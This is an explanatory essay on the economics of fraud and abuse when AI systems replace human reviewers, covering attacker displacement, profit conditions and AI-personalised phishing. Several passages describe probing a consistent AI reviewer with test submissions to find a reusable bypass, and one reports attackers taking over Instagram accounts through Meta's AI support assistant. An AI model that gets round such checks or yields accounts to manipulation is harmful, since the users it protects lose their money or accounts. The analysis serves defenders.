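# How attackers shift their effort when a defensive task moves from humans to AI

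## What changes when a machine takes over a defensive task

Online services protect themselves from fraud and abuse largely by screening mail, approving or refusing payments, vetting new accounts and removing posts that break their rules. Software has long handled the obvious cases and left people the ones that need judgement, but AI systems now make many of the judgement calls too. Meta plans to cut back on the outside firms that supply its human moderators and rely on AI instead, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

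Fraudsters, spammers and counterfeiters adjust when a machine takes over a defensive task. Attacker effort means the money, labour, skill and computing that attackers use, including to find ways past a defence. When a defence improves, attackers may give up, move their effort elsewhere or concentrate it on the new defence. How much the defender gains depends on which of these happens, and a defender who measures only the channel it automated will not know.

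In an example with invented figures, an online marketplace replaces its 100 human reviewers of new sellers with one AI model. Each reviewer reads 60 applications a day at $4 per application, so the team reads 6,000 of the 12,000 that arrive. The marketplace approves the other half, chosen at random, without review. The model checks all 12,000 at 5 cents each.

### What is different for the attacker

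The price of a check matters to an attacker because it determines how often the defender can afford to look. At 5 cents a check, the marketplace could re-examine every seller each week. Real price gaps are less extreme than in the illustration, but still large. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) had professional reviewers and six AI models sort the same 1,500 social-media videos by whether advertisers would want to avoid them. The human reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, and the models cost between $25 and $459. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact prices are out of date.

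AI checks can cost little enough to run on every case, and this full coverage can matter more than accuracy. Suppose human reviewers read only half of all seller applications and wrongly approve 20% of the fakes they read. A fake seller then has a 60% chance of getting in, because 50% of fakes go unread and another 10% are read and approved. If a model reads every application, that chance falls to 25%, even if the model is slightly less accurate and wrongly approves 25% of fakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in an early test by the company, one AI system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details. According to Meta, no review team had caught any of these attempts before.

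Uniform judgement helps the attacker more. Human reviewers often disagree. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that roughly half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, would have received a different decision from a different set of reviewers. Algorithms are more consistent. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) studied 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. The algorithms were so repeatable that the researchers could work out what verdict each applicant would have received from employers they never applied to.

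Job applicants aren't attackers, but the same repeatability is worth a lot to someone who is. Say a fraudster has one template for a fake application and sends it 100 times. If 100 reviewers each read one copy and each has an independent 20% chance of approving it, about 20 copies get through. A model that gives the same answer to the same input approves all 100 or none. Averaged over many templates, the model lets through 25 in 100, which is close to the human figure. The fraudster doesn't have to accept the average, though. He can send one copy, wait for the verdict, and send the other 99 only if it was a yes. (A real marketplace would probably notice 100 identical applications, so he would need some variation, and the marketplace could add some randomness to the model.)

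That trick depends on easy testing. In the 2000s, spammers opened accounts on Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, and kept sending themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, who worked on spam filtering. Human reviewers respond more slowly, and one reviewer's approval is a poor guide to what the next will approve.

A blind spot is faster to fix in a model than in a team of human reviewers. If 100 reviewers share one, the marketplace has to rewrite its guidance and retrain everyone. With a model, it makes one change, which applies to every later application. Hotmail pooled information from hundreds of millions of users, and its engineers could train a new filter from scratch in about an hour. Even so, Heckerman and his co-authors describe techniques that did well on years of old mail but that spammers adapted to within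 a week of deployment.

AI also makes different mistakes from people. In the video comparison by Levi and colleagues, one of Google's models caught 98% of the risky videos, slightly more than the 97% people caught, but 16% of the videos it flagged were harmless, against 2% for people. All six models, from three developers, labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and the human reviewer did not. False alarms like that hurt honest users, whereas an attacker wants a harmful item that every copy of the model passes every time. Buying models from several companies only partly solves this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models agree with one another more than they agree with the truth. The problem was worse among models from the same company and among larger models.

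### Four responses

A counterfeiter who finds that the marketplace's new model turns him away has four options:

- He can stop, and leave the counterfeit trade.
- He can move elsewhere, for example to a rival marketplace with laxer checks.
- He can change tactic, and pay real people to open seller accounts for him in their own names.
- He can invest in a bypass, spending months on finding a kind of application that the model always approves and then opening hundreds of accounts with it.

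Displacement, a term from the study of crime, is when attackers switch to another target, channel, time or tactic after a defence improves. A bypass is a reusable way of getting past a defence. Concentration is when attackers focus their effort on one defence because defeating it opens many targets.

Defenders have trouble telling these responses apart. Amazon reported that it blocked 6 million attempts by bad actors to open seller accounts in 2020, 2.5 million in 2021 and just over 800,000 in 2022. Amazon's *Brand Protection Report* (2024) put the figure for 2023 at just over 700,000. The company credits deterrence, which would mean that most of these people stopped trying. Its checks combined machine learning with human reviewers and one-on-one video calls, so the decline can't be attributed to AI alone. The figures also count only blocked attempts, so they would also fall if attackers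 made fewer and better attempts, or if more of them got in unnoticed. Valid complaints from brands about infringing products fell by more than 30% after 2020 while the catalogue grew, which makes a large rise in undetected bad actors less likely.

Some attackers changed tactics. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) describes brokers who recruit or deceive people into opening seller accounts to get around its identity checks. Chinese police working with Amazon detained 151 of these brokers in 2025. Other attackers may have gone to a competitor. PYMNTS's *Walmart Marketplace Hit by Scammers and Counterfeit Goods* relays a CNBC investigation that found at least 43 vendors on Walmart's site who had set up their accounts with another business's identity. Sellers and Walmart workers told CNBC that Walmart had relaxed its vetting to compete with Amazon. This is consistent with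 attackers moving from Amazon to Walmart, but it doesn't show that any of the 43 would otherwise have tried Amazon.

### Total risk and worst-case loss

A fall in successful attacks on one channel is therefore weak evidence that the defender is better off. The quantity to watch is total risk, the expected loss summed over all targets and channels, including those that the automated defence does not cover:

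total risk = sum over channels of (attempts × success rate × loss per success)

In the marketplace example, criminals can also break into the accounts of established sellers, a channel that the new model does not guard. The figures for this example are invented and cover one month.

| Channel | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With human reviewers* | | | | |
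| Fake new sellers | 1,000 | 60% | $500 | $300,000 |
| Account takeovers | 200 | 10% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | | | $400,000 |
| *With the AI model* | | | | |
| Fake new sellers | 400 | 25% | $500 | $50,000 |
| Account takeovers | 800 | 10% | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | | | | $450,000 |

The team that runs seller vetting has cut its losses by 83%, but the marketplace as a whole loses $50,000 more than before. All 600 attempts that left the sign-up channel went into takeovers, where the average attempt does $500 of damage, compared with $300 for a sign-up attempt under human review. Attackers attempt only what is profitable, and they had mostly avoided takeovers because each one takes more work.

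The result depends on how many attackers switch to takeovers. If only 300 of the 600 switch and the rest give up, total risk falls to $300,000, a quarter less than under human review. If 500 switch, the risk is the same as under human review. The same model can therefore be a good or a bad investment, depending on what the attackers it turns away do next. This total also leaves out honest sellers whom the model wrongly refuses, and a marketplace would want to count them separately.

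Expected loss is an average, and an average can hide a disaster. Worst-case loss is the loss from a rare event in which a defence fails everywhere at once. With human reviewers the marketplace hardly faces one. If each of the 1,000 fake applications has an independent 60% chance, the number that succeed will land between about 570 and 630 in 19 months out of 20. (Real reviewers share a training manual and some blind spots, so the true spread is wider.)

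Now suppose that each month there is a 1% chance that someone finds a bypass for the model and gets 10,000 fake sellers through before the marketplace closes the bypass. Such a month would cost $5 million. This risk raises the expected monthly loss from fake sellers from $50,000 to $100,000, which is still a third of what it was with human reviewers. But the bad month costs nearly 17 times as much as a typical month did under the old system, and the chance of at least one such month over five years is about 45%. A large company could absorb that loss and still benefit from the lower average, but a small one might go out of business.

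### The two rival claims

On one view, automation lowers total risk because a machine checks everything, a fix reaches every decision at once, and many attackers who lose an easy target don't find another as rewarding. Meta says that in early tests its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that bias and other faults in hiring may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces every outcome than when many do.

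The rival view is that automation mainly concentrates attackers' investment on a more valuable target. Baumann and colleagues describe this as a difference between distributed and centralised error. Learning how to please one human reviewer doesn't help with the next, but a single trick worked across AI reviewers. One automated pass over a research paper, which cost about 25 cents and added no new science, raised the scores from three AI models by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The gain was modest, but the models came from two different companies.

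Much larger failures have happened outside the laboratory. In 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through a Meta AI assistant. Meta had designed it to replace human agents in routine account recovery, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. In a notice to the state of Maine, Meta put the likely number at 20,225 accounts and blamed a bug in a separate piece of code, Roth reports in *Meta AI support chatbot exploit Instagram accounts*. If Meta is right about the cause, the AI's judgement wasn't the weak point, but a single flaw still let attackers into thousands of accounts.

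Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a single target always invites more gaming. They accept that, in one model of strategic applicants, gaming is most rewarding when there is only one evaluation. But where every employer has its own algorithm, an applicant may still do better to pick one and game it than to become a better candidate. They also suggest averaging the scores of many algorithms, so that fooling any one of them gains little. Their argument works well for hiring, where an applicant needs only one job, but less well for fraud. A counterfeiter wants hundreds of accounts, so a trick that works on one evaluator in fifty is far less useful than one that works on the only evaluator. Averaging also helps less if the component algorithms tend to make the same mistakes.

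Much of the disagreement is about amounts that someone could in principle measure: what share of blocked attackers move, how much damage they do after moving, and how much a bypass costs to find compared with what it earns before the defender closes it. The two claims can also both be true of one system. If 300 of the marketplace's 600 departing attackers give up, its total risk is lower than under human review, even after adding the $50,000 a month for a possible bypass. But it could also lose $5 million in a single month, which would almost certainly never have happened with its 100 human reviewers.

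## When an attack is worth its cost

Whether the marketplace's counterfeiter gives up, moves elsewhere or spends months on a bypass depends mostly on what pays. Most people neglect basic precautions, and most of them come to no harm. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks this is because criminals who want money have to make a profit, and many attacks that would work wouldn't pay. Security textbooks tend to leave this out. They assume one defender facing one attacker who keeps trying until he gets in or runs out of attacks, so the defender has to block every one. Herley objects that this can't be true of the internet as a whole, which had two billion users when he wrote. Even two million criminals would have had a thousand users each to deal with.

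### The profit condition

His condition for a financially motivated attack is that the average gain from an attempt must exceed the average cost:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the expected gain per attempt, averaged over all attempts, failures included, and C is the average cost. To see where the condition comes from, suppose an attacker makes N attempts. A fraction p of them succeed and each success brings in g dollars, so he earns N × p × g in all. If C(N) is the total cost of N attempts, he makes money only when N × p × g is greater than C(N). Dividing both sides by N gives

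p × g > C(N) / N

The cost has to include finding the target beforehand and turning access into money afterwards, as well as the attack itself.

In the marketplace example, again with invented figures, a counterfeiter spends $60 on each application and earns $300 from each account before the marketplace closes it. Against the human reviewers he succeeds 60% of the time, so an attempt earns him $180 on average, a profit of $120. Against the AI model he succeeds 25% of the time, so an attempt earns him $75, a profit of $15. He would lose money if the model let through fewer than 20% of fakes, so a defence can work well without being close to perfect. The model in the example lets through 25%, which removes seven eighths of his profit, but he will stay unless something else pays better than $15 an attempt.

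Herley argues that the cost of online crime matters, though people often treat it as negligible. If attacks cost nothing, he reasons, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. A program may find dozens of victims in a day, but there's no reason to expect it to find dozens more every day after that.

### Attacks that scale

The cost of some attacks hardly depends on how many people they reach. In a scalable attack, total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, so that doubling the targets adds little:

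C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Mass phishing emails and computer viruses are scalable. Every other attack takes some work on each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost. Herley puts most types of attack in this second group, including any con that needs a conversation and any email that relies on knowing something about the recipient.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) considered a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800, and assumed that it broke even. For the same $2,800, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim at the minimum wage can attack 386 people. The spam campaign reached about 900,000 times as many, so the attacker who works by hand needs a far higher success rate, far richer victims, or both.

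A higher success rate doesn't by itself make an attack worth its cost. In an experiment that Herley cites, targeted phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%, a 4.5-fold improvement. But one spammer earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Even if personalising his emails had raised his takings 4.5 times, it would have been profitable only if it cost less than about three thousandths of a cent per email, which is too little to pay for any human work.

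That leaves richer victims, and the targeted attacker has to be able to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough to help her, since fewer than 2% of people in the US have more than the average wealth. She does best to ignore nearly everybody else because they aren't worth the time, which keeps most people safe from targeted attacks.

### Choosing targets

An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone has to guess who will repay the effort. Herley treats this as a classification problem, much like a medical test. Call a target viable if the attack would succeed and the attacker could make more from it than he spends. Let d be the share of the population that is viable, and let T be the hit rate the attacker needs to stay in profit. He can't observe viability, but he can observe signs of it, such as someone's occupation or postcode. When d is small, Bayes' theorem gives approximately

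P(viable | sign) ≈ d × P(sign | viable) / P(sign | not viable)

The attacker needs the left-hand side to be at least T, so the sign must be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is viable and one attempt in 20 must succeed, so T/d is 0.05 / 0.0001, or 500. The attacker needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among other people, and such a sign is hard to find. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 viable targets and half of them show the sign. The attacker then gets 50 successes, and he can make at most 1,000 attempts to keep his hit rate at one in 20. So no more than 950 of the other 999,900 people can show the sign, which is fewer than one in a thousand. (The exact ratio is 526, because T/d is a slight approximation.) For comparison, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely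 to come back positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without, and that test has decades of research and millions of cases behind it.

As viable targets get rarer, the attacker has to be more selective, so he misses a larger share of them. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley gives an example in which a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 82% of the viable targets. If 1% are viable, he profits most by attacking only 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

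An attacker with a small budget can run out of money before his first success, even if the attack is very profitable in the long run. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without succeeding. He also can't easily tell bad luck from a bad plan, since he can learn what viable targets look like only by finding many of them.

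Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an implausible story saves scammers work. Sending the first email takes almost no money or effort, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes a lot of work. Scammers therefore don't want replies from people who will see through them after weeks of emails. A story that most people find ridiculous leaves them with the few who might pay.

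The same reasoning bears on whether a shared defence is a more tempting target than many separate ones. Herley takes the 34% case and splits the same vulnerable people among 20 weaknesses, each of which needs its own attack. The share of them who become victims drops to about 2% because each weakness is now too rare to be worth much, even though each person is as easy to rob as before.

### Access is not yet money

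A thief who steals a bank password still has to get the money out. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from a US rule that limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50. Banks that have to refund customers can't let someone move money irreversibly with only a password. If they did, any dishonest customer could send her savings to a second account of her own, report a theft and collect a refund.

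Thieves therefore need money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Mules often think this is a real job. Suppose a thief moves $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief keeps the $8,100, and the mule loses that amount instead of the victim.

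A mule is good for one or two transfers, and there are never enough of them. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate by Cisco from 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each one that mules could handle. Researchers who watched a single network of infected computers for ten days saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords, or about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using them all would take 300,000 mules. Sellers on criminal forums asked for 5% of an account's balance at most, which suggests that emptying the account was by far the harder part. (These are asking prices, and nobody knows how many sales took place.)

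How easily money can leave an account also affects whom criminals attack. According to *Phishing and Money Mules*, 40% of phishing sites in 2007 targeted PayPal, which handled $12 billion in payments that year. The four largest US asset managers together accounted for less than 1% of phishing, even though one of them, Fidelity, managed $1.3 trillion. Fidelity's logins were no stronger than PayPal's, but its customers rarely send money to strangers, which PayPal customers do all the time.

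If mules are the bottleneck, a better defence at an earlier stage may achieve nothing. A gang with 10,000 stolen passwords and enough mules to empty 100 accounts would still empty 100 if an AI mail filter cut its passwords to 5,000. The filter's statistics would look excellent despite this. For the same reason, a gang that learns to steal three times as many passwords doesn't make three times as much money.

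Florêncio and Herley limit their claims to the bank accounts of US consumers, and some of what they describe has changed. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) cites Bitcoin as a technology that changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. Money mules probably matter much less for crimes where the victim can pay in cryptocurrency.

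### Weakest link or sum of efforts

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that someone who attacks a whole population at once faces the sum of everyone's defensive efforts, because his return is the average over everyone he tries. Each person who takes precautions lowers that average a little, which protects careless people as well. In the textbook weakest-link account, by contrast, the attacker finds the one gap in the defenses, and the strength of the rest doesn't matter.

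Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an attacker who knew the name could occasionally get into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. If, to use invented numbers, a dog's name opens one account in 10,000 and that account yields $1,000, each name is worth 10 cents on average. Someone paid the US minimum wage would have to find each name in about 50 seconds to break even.

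Once an attacker has settled on a particular victim, the weakest-link view holds if a single success is enough. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, describe an attacker who emails every employee of one company and needs only one of them to click. But if the company checks every request for access, wherever it comes from, the attacker has to succeed several times in a row and the defender has to catch him only once. Garg and Dev hypothesise that AI will narrow the gap between attacker and defender in both situations, though they have no measurements.

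If a million people stop judging emails for themselves and rely on one shared filter, the weakest-link account applies to all of them at once.

### What AI does to the attacker's costs

The argument that most people aren't worth a targeted attack depends on the price of human time. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one particular recipient and writes a fraudulent email for them, was a standard example of an attack that doesn't scale, but language models can now do the research and the writing.

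*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-personalised phishing on 7,700 people at a university, as part of the university's security training. From only an email address, the system searched the web, had a language model turn the top five results into a short profile, and had another write an email to fit. Generic phishing emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, whether a person or a model had written them, compared with 10.0% for AI-personalised emails and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand. Personalising an email with AI cost about 3 cents. The researchers used only freely available models on their own computers and did not try to optimise the attack, so they regard the 10% as a lower bound. People with little or moderate information about them online clicked most, so a small public profile was not much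 protection.

We can put these figures directly into the profit condition. The $5 cost of a handwritten email below is invented and represents about 15 minutes of work.

| Type of email | Click rate | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | close to $0 | close to $0 |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | $5.00 | $20.70 |

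Without AI, personalised phishing beats generic phishing only if a click is worth more than about $25 to the attacker. AI lowers that threshold to about 50 cents, though handwritten emails remain the best choice for victims whose clicks are worth more than about $35. So AI makes the biggest difference to ordinary people, whom targeted attackers used to ignore. Even with AI, personalising emails at 3 cents each would have been about a thousand times too expensive for a spammer in 2010.

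*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI and human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, against 12% for ordinary phishing emails and 56% for AI with some human help. With only 101 participants in four groups, the experiment could have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty points. The participants had also signed up to receive what they thought were targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied, which probably explains why so many clicked. The larger study is better evidence of how much personalisation adds, but this one used stronger commercial models, and such models have improved a great deal since. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

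Writing a phishing email with AI now costs almost nothing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the price at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email with a commercial model, not counting the cost of sending the emails or collecting the money.

Cheap attempts also make it less important to choose targets well. Suppose that a viable target yields $100 and that one person in 10,000 is viable. At $5 an attempt, the attacker needs one success in 20, so the signs he relies on must be 500 times as common among viable targets as in the whole population, as in Herley's example. At 3 cents an attempt, he needs one success in about 3,300, and the signs need to be only three times as common, so a job title might be enough. The scammer with the unbelievable story could also gain. If a model handled the correspondence, three weeks of fruitless emails with a sceptic would cost him very little, so he could write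 a more believable first email.

Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attacks on software. In their model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to use it. That cost is much the same whether a program has a thousand users or a million, so criminals concentrate on popular programs. The researchers had a language model examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the human work of checking the 54 reports. They concluded that this was still too expensive for a criminal to profit from.

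That was in May 2025, and they expected prices to fall. One small model was by then over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at its launch two years earlier, and it was better at finding passwords in a large archive of company emails. Another hundredfold fall would reduce the $270 to $2.70. Attackers can also tolerate errors that would rule AI out for many other jobs. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, attackers lose about a tenth of their income.

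AI may also increase what attackers gain from each victim. Ransomware gangs lock people's files and demand payment because almost everyone wants their files back, though many people would pay more for something else. When Carlini and colleagues gave a model the archived emails of 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, it worked out that one of them was having an affair. Processing the whole archive at that level would have cost several thousand dollars, so whether this attack is worthwhile also depends on price. Searching for passwords was closer to being profitable. Conventional software found just over 300 passwords in the archive for $1.50, and language models found more than 600 for $60 to $100, which is worthwhile if a password sells for more than about 40 cents.

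Irregular's 2026 essay *Offense at Scale* extends the argument to skilled intrusions. A software firm with 50 employees has had little to fear from expert hackers, mainly because there are few of them and they have more valuable targets. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calls this "attacker scarcity". It argues that models are now taking over the steps that used to need an expert, which would make such firms realistic targets. Its tests support the claim that models are taking over these steps. But the essay gives no figures for what an intrusion costs with and without AI, so we can only guess which less valuable targets are now worth attacking.

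Defenders can use the same technology. Heiding and colleagues also asked a model to sort 381 emails, and it caught 97.25% of the phishing with no false alarms. If a filter did as well against the AI-personalised emails in the university study, the click rate would fall from 10% to under 0.3%, and the cost per click would rise from 30 cents to about $11. Most of the victims that AI had made profitable to target would be unprofitable again. But the 97.25% detection rate comes from a fixed set of emails. An attacker who could test different versions on the filter first would do better, and would have more reason to do so now that so much depended on the filter.

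### Attackers who don't need a profit

Some attackers have motives other than money. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, sabotage, the theft of trade secrets and national security. Herley explicitly limits his argument to financial crime. Someone who wants to read a minister's email succeeds as soon as he gets in, and doesn't need money mules. That access may be worth far more to a government than any criminal could sell it for.

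Part of the model still applies to these attackers because their resources are limited, but they respond differently to a higher cost. Suppose a thief and a saboteur each have $10,000, each attempt costs $1, and an attempt earns the thief $5 on average. If a new defence raises the cost to $10, the thief loses money on average and stops. The saboteur never expected to get his money back, so he continues, but he can make only 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating the defence, at least one will probably succeed.

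States are short of people more than money. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis, arguing that they already had all the resources they could need and that the models of the day would add little. That seems right for the targets a state wants most, but less convincing for the rest of its list. Suppose an intelligence agency has enough specialists to work on 200 targets a year. The 201st target is safe, however poor its security, until AI lets each specialist handle twice as many. Irregular makes a similar point about large companies, which have been able to plan for a small number of serious attempts because few groups could keep up a long campaign against them.

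A defender who faces such attackers can't dismiss an attack just because it would be unprofitable. For the few targets that a state or a saboteur cares about most, the weakest-link view is close to correct. The attacker's motive also matters when many organisations share a defence. A thief who finds a bypass has to turn it into money before the defender closes it, which is hard enough to limit the damage, whereas a saboteur can use it against all of them on the first day. AI systems supervised by other AI systems have no profit to make either, so the profit condition gives no reason to expect them to stop when a bypass becomes expensive.

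## Where blocked attackers go

A counterfeiter who gives up on the marketplace still has his time, money and stock of fakes, and how much the new model helps everyone else depends on what he does with them. For decades, criminologists have studied what burglars and car thieves do when they are blocked, usually by counting crimes around places that had just improved their security.

### Two channels and one budget

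The following illustration uses invented numbers. Attackers can work on two channels, A and B, and each channel pays them

return = v × √effort

where v stands for how easy the channel is to exploit. The square root is there because attackers take the best targets first, so four times the effort brings in only twice as much. For now, assume that victims lose exactly what attackers gain. Both channels start with v = 10, and the attackers have 100 units of effort to spend.

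Attackers earn most when the last unit of effort brings in the same amount on both channels, because otherwise they could gain by moving effort from one to the other. The last unit brings in v / (2√effort), so they do best by splitting effort in proportion to v². While the channels are equally easy, with v = 10 for both, attackers put 50 units into each. Each channel then loses 10 × √50, or about 71, for a total of about 141.

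The defender automates channel A, which halves its v to 5. The ratio of v² becomes 25 to 100, so the attackers leave 20 units on A and put 80 on B. The team in charge of A can truthfully report that its losses fell by 68%, from 71 to 22. But losses on B rise from 71 to 89, so total losses fall by only 21%, to 112. Even a perfect defence on A would leave total losses of 100, because the attackers would put everything into B.

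That calculation assumes that the attackers have exactly 100 units of effort and no other use for them. Suppose instead that they can buy as much effort as they like at about 0.71 a unit, which is what the last unit earned before automation. They start from the same 50/50 split. Automation doesn't make B any easier to attack, so they still buy 50 units for it. Only 12.5 units are still worth buying for A, so they stop buying the other 37.5. Losses on B don't change, and total losses fall to 88.

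| | Effort on A | Effort on B | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| After, with a fixed budget | 20 | 80 | 22 | 89 | 112 |
| After, with effort at 0.71 a unit | 12.5 | 50 | 18 | 71 | 88 |

Displacement therefore depends on how scarce attackers' effort is and what else they could do with it. Attackers with a fixed budget had been passing up chances on B because they were busy on A, whereas those who could buy more effort had already taken every chance on B that was worth the price. Most real attackers probably fall between these two cases. In the fixed-budget case, the last unit of effort earns only 0.56 after automation, so if attackers could earn 0.60 a unit at something harmless, they would move about 13 units there and the total loss would be 104.

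Attackers always end up poorer in this model, but victims may not be better off. A dollar that attackers make on B might cost victims several dollars, for instance if a thief wrecks an account to steal a little money from it. With a fixed budget, automating A raises total losses if a dollar made on B does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a dollar made on A. Criminologists call a shift to more harmful crime malign displacement. This happened on the marketplace when fraudsters switched from fake sellers to account takeovers.

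If A and B belong to different companies, A's owner saves 48 by automating, but 19 of that is loss shifted to B's owner. B's owner then has more reason to automate than A's owner had, because automating would cut B's losses from 89 to 35. It would also push some attackers back to A. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, describe the same race among countries with a common enemy. Each country's defences divert some attacks to the others, and the countries spend more on defence than is best for them as a group.

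### What evaluations of crime prevention found

The opposite of displacement is a diffusion of benefits, in which attacks also decrease on targets the improved defence does not cover. This can happen because offenders overestimate how far the new defence extends or decide that the whole area is no longer worth the trouble.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier, such as street closures and identity checks. The evaluations looked for side effects 574 times in total, and found displacement in 26% of these observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down 572 of the observations by type.

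| Type | What offenders change | Times examined | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied in the bottom row only because of the spatial observations, which make up almost half of the total. Displacement was more common than diffusion in every other row, and without the spatial row the figures would be 28% for displacement and 17% for diffusion. Most of the evidence that benefits spread therefore comes from neighbouring streets.

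Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the effects on surrounding areas with the gains. When crime did move in those studies, less tended to move than was prevented, so the measures were still worthwhile on average.

These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the underlying studies were too weak to support a confident answer. Researchers can also miss displacement entirely if offenders move to a district that shares no data or to crimes that victims rarely report. The guide cites internet fraud as an example of a crime that is hard to detect.

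Later reviews have mostly dealt with hot spots policing, in which police concentrate on the few street corners or buildings where crime clusters. In *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) found 78 tests of this approach, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions. The average effect was small, and crime in the surrounding streets was more likely to fall than to rise. Braga and Weisburd (2020) quote a 2018 report by Weisburd and Majmundar that came to the same conclusion.

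*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by the British security-threat research centre CREST, gives a less reassuring count. It found 69 studies published up to March 2021 that had tried to measure displacement, and 38 of them (55%) found signs of it in some form. That is about twice the figure from Guerette and Bowers, but CREST counted a study if it found any displacement at all, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each test for displacement separately. If a study tests for displacement five times, with an independent 26% chance of finding it each time, it will find it at least once about 78% of the time, so both reviews could be right.

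### Why many offenders stay put

According to the guide, whether an offender moves depends on how motivated he is, how well he knows the alternatives and how many opportunities are within reach. If the local supermarket hires a guard, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to look for something that pays about as well. Even they need time to scout new places or learn new methods, so they commit less crime for a while.

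In two of the guide's cases, offenders were after money and still didn't seem to move to other crimes. Banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, and crimes at the machines fell with no sign of an increase in bank robberies or other robberies. In Sweden, new identification procedures for cheques greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no increase in a range of other crimes. Both measures removed an unusually easy way to make money. In terms of the illustration, v on the remaining channels may have been so low, in general or for people with those particular skills, that hardly anyone thought them worth the effort.

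### Protection that thieves can't see

A thief who sees a lock on one car can try the next, but he can't tell which cars have a hidden device. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, and in the US nothing on the outside showed whether a car had one. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. They recover 95% of stolen cars that have Lojack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall.

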